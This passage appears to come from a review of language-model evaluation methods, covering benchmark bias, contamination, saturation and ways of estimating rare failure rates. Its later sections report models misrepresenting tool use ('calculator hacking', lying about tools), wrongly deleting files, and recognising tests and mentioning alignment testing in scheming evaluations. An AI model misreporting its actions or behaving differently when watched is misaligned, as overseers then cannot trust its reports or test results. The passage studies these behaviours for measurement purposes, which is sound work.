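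Larger benchmarks have the same weakness. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool that searches more than 20 benchmarks for items relevant to a particular use. When it searched for items on writing programming functions, most of the results were in Python, and the ranking of models changed from one subset to another. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show that a model can handle larger ones.

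One recommendation is to use random or stratified sampling from a defined range of possible items. For a targeted set, that means listing the structures and words in which the phenomenon occurs, sampling from all of them, and reporting scores by template as well as overall.

### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers to a share k of the items and would get a share a of the others right scores k + (1 − k) × a. If its true accuracy is 60% and it has memorised a quarter of the items, it scores 70%. On newly written items of equal difficulty, it would score 60%. Bean and colleagues cite a comparison in which models did significantly better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, than on new, similar questions.

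A developer can also raise a score without copying any test items. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples to BERT's training data, made in the same way as HANS but with none of its items. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. To see what BERT had learned, they repeated the training with some templates left out and tested it on those. The table shows six of the omitted templates.

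| Template left out of the extra training | Example | Correct answer | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 100% |
| Relative clause on the subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. → The senator saw the actor. | No | 1% | 93% |
| "Paid" meaning "who were paid" | The senators paid in the office danced. → The senators paid in the office. | No | 0% | 7% |
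| Two nouns joined by "and" | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | No | 39% | 8% |
| Relative clause rearranged | The athlete who the judges saw called the manager. → The judges saw the athlete. | Yes | 98% | 20% |
| Passive made active | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100% | 0% |

Some of the learning carried over to new templates. But BERT's training also included many passive sentences whose answer was "no", and it probably learned to answer "no" to all of them. A developer who tested only the templates used in training would have missed this.

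Training on examples of a phenomenon is a reasonable way to teach it, and in this case it also improved BERT's results on a separate set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. But the original test then no longer shows how well the model handles new cases. Evaluators should therefore hold back whole templates as well as individual items. Macketanz and colleagues keep half of their test set private, which guards against copying, but a developer could still train on new sentences modelled on the public half.

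### Scores near the ceiling

As systems improve, a targeted set may no longer distinguish them. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 98% and 99% and make independent mistakes. By the earlier formula, detecting this difference with 80% power would take about 2,300 items. GPT-4o's 97% score for pronouns came from a hundred items, which is far too few to detect a difference this small.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so close together, and so near the highest level anyone has reached, that the test cannot separate the models. The paper's saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. The index is close to 1 when the scores are almost equal. By this measure, 29 of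 the 60 had high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers estimated the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test of n items as if it had only √n. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on 10,000 items, the index is 0.78, which counts as high. With the real number of items, it would be practically zero. When they recalculated the index with real test sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

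Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the trend in the raw figures was weak. Keeping test items private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if the test is valid and models have mastered the task. The set can then be used to check that later versions haven't lost the ability. Before concluding that models have mastered the task, an evaluator should try new and harder examples of the same phenomenon, since the old ones may have covered only its easy cases. The highest score achievable in practice may also be below 100%, as it was in Guillou and Hardmeier's pronoun study.

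### Items chosen because a model failed them

Keeping only the items that an existing model gets wrong makes a test harder, but it also biases the test against that model. Suppose models A and B are each right on 80% of items and make independent mistakes. On the items that A failed, A scores 0% and B still scores 80%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. A third model that shares half of A's failures scores 50%.

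Choosing test items because a model failed them also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 2% of the items on a yes-or-no test have the wrong label and a model gives the true answer 95% of the time. The model then appears to fail 6.8% of the items: 4.9% because its answer is wrong and 1.9% because the label is wrong. In a test set built from these items, 28% of the labels would be wrong.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this kind of selection with 18 models. Their method trains simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the items, deletes the items the classifiers usually get right, and repeats. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none exceeded 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model. Nearly every model ranked lower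 when it was the filter, and the order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Annotators had agreed less about the remaining items, which may have been mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

Burkert and colleagues took several precautions against these problems. Linguists wrote sentences while a program showed them which of five models misjudged each one, and a sentence qualified only if at least two models misjudged it. None of the five was a developer's flagship model. The linguists were paid only for qualifying sentences, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones, so two colleagues reviewed each sentence without knowing which models had misjudged it. About one in six sentences failed.

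The researchers then measured the remaining bias by rescoring each model family on items selected without using that family. The score was a correlation, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best model reached only 0.36. Relative to the other models, Meta's gained 0.11, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07 each. Two newer xAI models had also been at a disadvantage, although neither had been used to choose items. Google's models gained only 0.02 and OpenAI's lost 0.01, so the bias had little effect on the top of the ranking.

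Gardner and colleagues avoided this bias by having experts edit items without seeing any model's answers. Evaluators who need a model to find hard items can use several unrelated models, and should leave those models and any closely related ones out of the ranking.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

If a test measures a general ability, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that need that ability. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked this for four commonsense tests, including one about physical objects and one about social situations. They ran 23 open models on the tests, repaired versions of the tests, and eight other tasks.

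The commonsense scores best predicted results on two of the tasks, tracking people's false beliefs and judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. The three best models on a commonsense test were rarely the three best on another task. The tests predicted tasks in their own area no better than tasks in other areas. After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation remained significant.

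The repaired versions predicted no better than the originals. WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but the correlation for a paraphrased version was only 0.35. Fixing an obvious fault in a test may therefore not make it a better predictor.

These results are a reason to avoid broad claims, but they are weaker evidence about tests of a single phenomenon, because commonsense is a much wider category than pronoun translation. Some of the other tasks were also very small. One had 31 items, which gives a standard error of up to 9 points, so only a strong relationship would be detectable. For narrow phenomena, the closest evidence is Maka and colleagues' experiment, in which extra training on grammatical gender barely improved performance on formality.

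The conclusion can also depend on the statistical method. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied two standard tests of validity to benchmarks of economically useful work. One tested whether the scores reflected anything beyond general ability, and the other tested whether several underlying abilities predicted held-out scores better than one. The tests led to opposite conclusions, so the paper recommends that anyone claiming validity state which kind of test supports the claim.

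### The case against targeted sets

Possible phenomena are unlimited, so no collection of targeted sets is complete, and a developer can usually find a set on which their own system wins. The sets also tend to be small. If an evaluator compares two equally good systems on 107 phenomena at the 5% significance level, about five will show a significant difference by chance. The items are unrepresentative by design, so their average score does not estimate performance on any real body of text.

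Many benchmarks may also be redundant. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid some of the models' scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was below 15% for 35 of 49 benchmarks. A critic could reasonably conclude that evaluators should focus on one large, well-sampled test.

These are good reasons not to rank systems by targeted scores, but they matter much less for diagnosis. A developer who wants to know whether a system can use *er* and *sie* does not need a sample that represents all of German. A few dozen varied items are enough to reveal a large failure, and testing new items can show whether a surprising result was due to chance. Predicted scores are a poor substitute for a targeted test, since an error of 15% on a score of 80 is 12 points. They also depend on the usual pattern of strengths, which a model may not have. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's two systems,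 for example, scored alike on news but not on pronouns.

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets, like other challenge sets, have only "negative predictive power", since they can reveal a weakness but cannot confirm that a system has the ability being tested. Even a failure can mislead if people also misread the sentence, or if a contrastive test penalises a mistake that the system almost never makes in its own output. Before changing a system, a developer should therefore read the failed answers and test the same phenomenon in differently worded, more natural sentences.

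## From a targeted score to a rate in real use

A targeted test measures how well a system does when a phenomenon comes up. To turn that score into a rate in real use, the evaluator also needs to estimate how often the phenomenon occurs, using a sample of ordinary text or a log of real requests.

### Weighting the German pronouns

ContraPro contains equal numbers of *es*, *sie* and *er*, but in the training data that Müller and colleagues used, a word-matching program linked 33.4% of instances of "it" to *es*, 8.4% to *sie* and 5.8% to *er*. Dividing each share by the sum of all three, 47.6%, gives weights of 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. The weighted accuracy is the sum of each pronoun's weight times the accuracy on that pronoun.

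| System | *es* | *sie* | *er* | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, training-data weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no context | 85% | 31% | 17% | 44% | 67% |
| Recurrent, previous sentence in both languages | 88% | 36% | 32% | 52% | 72% |
| Best design, before a change to its parameters | 84% | 40% | 41% | 55% | 71% |
| Recurrent, best with context | 87% | 48% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
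| A program that always answers *es* | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 70% |

The gain from context shrinks from 16 points to about 8, because nearly all of it came from the two less common pronouns. The systems in the second and third rows swap ranks. A program that always answers *es* would beat the system without context, so a reader who cared only about how many pronouns were wrong might not notice that the system could barely use *er*.

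These weighted figures are only an illustration. The counts include uses of "it" that refer to nothing, as in "it is raining", which ContraPro leaves out. German often uses *es* in these cases, so the weight of *es* is probably too high and the real gain somewhat larger. The counts also come from the training data for a news translation task, while the accuracies come from subtitles. More than half of all instances of "it" matched some other word or none, and ContraPro has no items for those. Sampling noise is a smaller problem, because with 4,000 items per pronoun the standard error of each weighted accuracy is only about 0.4 points.

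### Sampling the risky cases separately

The pronoun calculation is an example of stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the inputs into groups, called strata, samples each one separately and weights the results by each stratum's share of real use. With W for a stratum's share, n for the number of items sampled from it and p̂ for the failure rate among them:

overall rate = Σ W × p̂

standard error = √( Σ W² × p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n )

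Suppose one request in a thousand mentions a backup, and an assistant wrongly deletes files in one in a hundred of those requests. If an evaluator draws 2,000 requests that mention a backup from usage logs and sees 20 deletions, their estimated contribution to the overall rate is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 22% of that estimate. An evaluator who sampled all requests at random would need about two million of them to see 20 such deletions.

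This saving depends on the other 99.9% of requests being safe. Suppose the evaluator also tests 2,000 of those and sees no deletions. If the true rate among them is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 2,000 requests without a failure rule out only rates above 0.15%, which is 150 times what the backup requests contribute to the overall rate. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 requests without a failure. Stratified sampling reduces the number of requests needed to measure a known danger, but it doesn't help with a danger nobody has thought of.

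The bound also assumes that the requests are a random sample of real use and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge catches only a share s of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(s × n).

### Giving each item its own weight

Importance sampling extends the same idea to individual inputs. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, and let h(x) be 1 if the model shows the behaviour on x and 0 otherwise. The evaluator samples n inputs from q and calculates

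estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

An input that is ten times as common in the test as in real use gets a weight of one tenth. The weighted estimate is correct on average as long as the test can produce every input on which the model might fail in real use.

In the backup example, suppose half of 4,000 test requests mention a backup. Each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. Twenty deletions among the backup requests give the same estimate as before, one in 100,000. A single deletion among the others would add about one in 2,000, fifty times that estimate, so the estimate can look stable for a long time and then jump.

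The ideal test would contain only the inputs on which the model fails, in proportion to how often users send them. Every sample would then have the same weight, and the estimate would have no variance. Building this test would require already knowing the failure rate, so evaluators look for a sampling distribution q that roughly resembles the ideal one.

They also require p(x) and q(x). When an expert or a language model writes prompts to provoke a failure, nobody knows how likely a user is to type them, so the failure rate on those prompts can't be converted into a rate in real use. A model's outputs are easier to weight than its inputs, because a language model assigns a probability to any text it might write.

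Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this fact to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed request. They altered the internal activations of a copy of the model so that it gave harmful replies more often, sampled from the copy, and weighted each reply by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. They could mix the original's probabilities into the copy's, or switch to the original partway through a reply, to ensure that every reply the original could give remained possible. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with the rates in 10,000 ordinary samples from the original model. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, but at that rate 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful reply about 95% of the time.

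Their results also show that testing one reply per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes fails on. When each model gave its single most likely reply, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) both failed on 1.6% of 313 requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, Llama failed at least once on 74.0% of the requests and Qwen on 63.9%. These totals are reliable only if the judge is very accurate, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the model never failed.

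Rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often thousands of users would get a harmful reply when they ask for the same thing in their own words.

### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator with access to real conversations can avoid the weights altogether. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used past conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after its release. Their method has four steps:

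1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a language model grade each reply for each kind of misbehaviour, using instructions that stay fixed from then on.
4. After the release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 series releases, between August 2025 and March 2026. It looked at 20 categories of misbehaviour, some involving disallowed content and others dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. It excluded business customers, people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. Because the same graders produced the forecasts and the outcomes, the study tests how well the method predicts the graders' counts.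 The comparison would not reveal errors that the graders make consistently.

OpenAI's existing test uses deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

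Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts came from a single category. No model failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the test predicted no change each time, while the rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

The simulation's advantage, 12 against 7, is less certain than it looks. The simulation was right in five cases where the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. Under an exact version of McNemar's test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

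The researchers also compared the simulation with a simple baseline that was harder to beat, a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. The simulation was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score over all 20 was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The result for the large changes matters more, because a developer mainly wants to be warned about those. But the developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so the warnings come with false signals in the rest.

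The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been off by a factor of only about 3.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay and the real service. With a perfect replay, changes in what users asked would have put forecasts off by a factor of at most about 2.5. Most forecasts were much more accurate than the one for calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

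Replaying is hardest when the model uses tools. Web pages change, and an unreleased model could do damage on live systems. For coding agents, the researchers had a second model imitate the tools' responses. A model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the imitating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and records of earlier tool use, but only 11.6% of the time when it lacked this material.

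Few outside evaluators have access to a company's conversations, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were rougher, with the average error rising from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. They identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. The limit is stricter for a new kind of misbehaviour that has no grader yet. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 real replies, they could rule out only those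 more common than about one in 35,000, which is 20/n instead of 3/n. For rarer failures, they suggest sampling more of the conversations in which a failure is likely and correcting for this afterwards, as in stratified sampling.

### Tests that models can recognise

Weighting inputs by how often they occur doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently because an input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues checked how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by showing it transcripts of its own runs, in a fresh session, and asking which each one was. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the runs from six groups of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The clues were mostly obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

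A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice it unprompted. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 26.8% of runs in tests for scheming, 1.2% in tests for cheating on tasks, 0.018% in real conversations, and zero in the four groups of capability tests. A model that recognises a test of pronouns or arithmetic also has little reason to answer differently, so the threat to those tests is small. The threat is serious for tests of misconduct, because a low score may show only how the model behaves when it appears to be under observation.

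The six groups did not include OpenAI's own difficult prompts. Those come from real conversations, so they may be much harder to recognise.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Suppose an evaluator has tested a model on 1,000 requests and seen no failures, and the model will soon receive 100,000 similar requests. The 3/n bound allows up to 300 failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to improve on this bound by measuring how close each request came to producing a failure.

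For each request, they measured the probability p that the model's reply shows the behaviour. For most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific reply, or of a keyword in it, which is much cheaper than sampling thousands of replies. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. According to extreme value theory, the largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of three types of distribution. The researchers assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each probability to a score:

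ψ = −log(−log p)

Under this assumption, the logarithm of the share of requests with a score above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b, for high values of ψ. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one request in n should exceed, and converting back gives the corresponding probability:

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

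The slope a is negative, so pₙ rises with n, and −log pₙ shrinks by the same factor every time n is multiplied by ten. For example, suppose one request in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 100,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a drop of one sixth. Two more drops of one sixth give 9.6 and 8.0, so the forecast probability is about 0.007% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 0.03% for the riskiest of 100,000.

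The researchers made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 requests and compared them with results on much larger sets, usually 10,000 to 90,000 requests. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the requests instead of only the top ten. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity to forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
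|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among n requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with a probability above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Probability of at least one failure in n replies, forecast from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The chance of at least one failure can be large even when each request is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

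An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. So the method usually works fairly well but sometimes fails badly, and the evaluator has no error bar to tell the two cases apart. Its forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

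The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. This was true in the experiments because a language model wrote all the requests from the same instructions. Real users change what they ask, and people who want a model to misbehave adapt to its refusals. The method corrects for the difference in scale between a test and real use, but not for the difference in content.

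### Estimates when sampling finds nothing

Extrapolation needs some requests with a measurable probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a case that provides even less information. The model always gives its most likely next token, so each input either produces the target token or doesn't. The task, called low probability estimation, is to find the probability that a random input produces the target token.

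The researchers used very small Transformers, with one, two or four layers, so that they could check the estimates. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost always miss the target token.

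Two of their methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, works from the model's final internal activations on the 65,000 inputs, so it doesn't need to find such an input. It splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. The calculation is valid only if the two parts are independent, and they are only approximately independent.

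To compare the methods, the researchers used the Itakura–Saito loss. With p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate:

loss = p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. On the four-layer model, giving the same best guess every time had an average loss of 2.62. The recombination method reduced this to 2.16, and the better of the importance sampling methods reduced it to 1.48. A loss of 1.48 is about what an estimate four times too low or eleven times too high would have. So the methods get information from a sample in which the event never occurs, but their estimates are still rough, and the models tested are far smaller than any in commercial use.

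Even these figures are somewhat flattering. Some of the estimates were exactly zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an evaluator of a real model would not have those probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero:

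loss = ∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily guessing too low is penalized relative to guessing too high. The two penalties are roughly equal when α is about 1.5, and the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss when α = 2 and ε = 0. Each loss is also multiplied by a power of p so that events of different rarity can be compared.

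The best method depended on α. With α at 1.5, a new method from the paper beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. With α at 2, the recombination method was better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept may well prefer a method that overestimates, but someone allocating a limited budget for investigations may not. Evaluators should decide whether they prefer overestimates before comparing methods.

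### Reaching a rare event in steps

Parulekar and Liu's new method belongs to a family that splits a rare event into several more common ones. Suppose a score s measures how close an output is to the event, which occurs when s reaches a level L. With increasing levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to L:

P(s ≥ L) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L | s ≥ the level before)

If each factor is about one in ten, five of them multiply to one in 100,000, and about a thousand samples are enough to estimate each one. At each level, the evaluator discards the samples below it, copies the rest and changes the copies at random, keeping only changes that leave a copy above the level.

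Parulekar and Liu applied this to a model's internal activations, scoring each by the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token. They had to assume a shape for the distribution of activations, and some estimates were far too low when the assumed tails were wrong.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a method that needs only a model's replies. They point out that direct tests, including tools such as Bloom that measure how often a behaviour occurs across generated scenarios, become imprecise when the behaviour is very rare. They measured a harmless but expensive failure, replies of 20,000 tokens or more. They defined a distribution of prompts by converting random numbers into short strings of tokens.

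For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the replies to the first 1,000 prompts had at least 878 tokens. Starting from the prompts that produced those replies, the researchers built a second set whose replies all reached that length, and the longest tenth of these had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the step raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the replies in the final set reached 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 runs, and ordinary sampling would have found about one such reply in the same number. The researchers checked the method against ordinary sampling in four settings, two with over-long replies and two with replies that keep repeating the same words, and the average estimates agreed. They make no claim about accuracy at much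 lower probabilities.

The method only works with a score that rises gradually as a model gets closer to the failure. Reply length is ideal for this, but a model either deletes a file or doesn't, so an evaluator would have to find a way to measure how close it came to deleting the file.

The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues built one prompt distribution from each tested model's own vocabulary and another from a small Qwen model's vocabulary. For NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of an over-long reply was 54.5% under the first and 0.93% under the second. The researchers therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often the failure happens in use.
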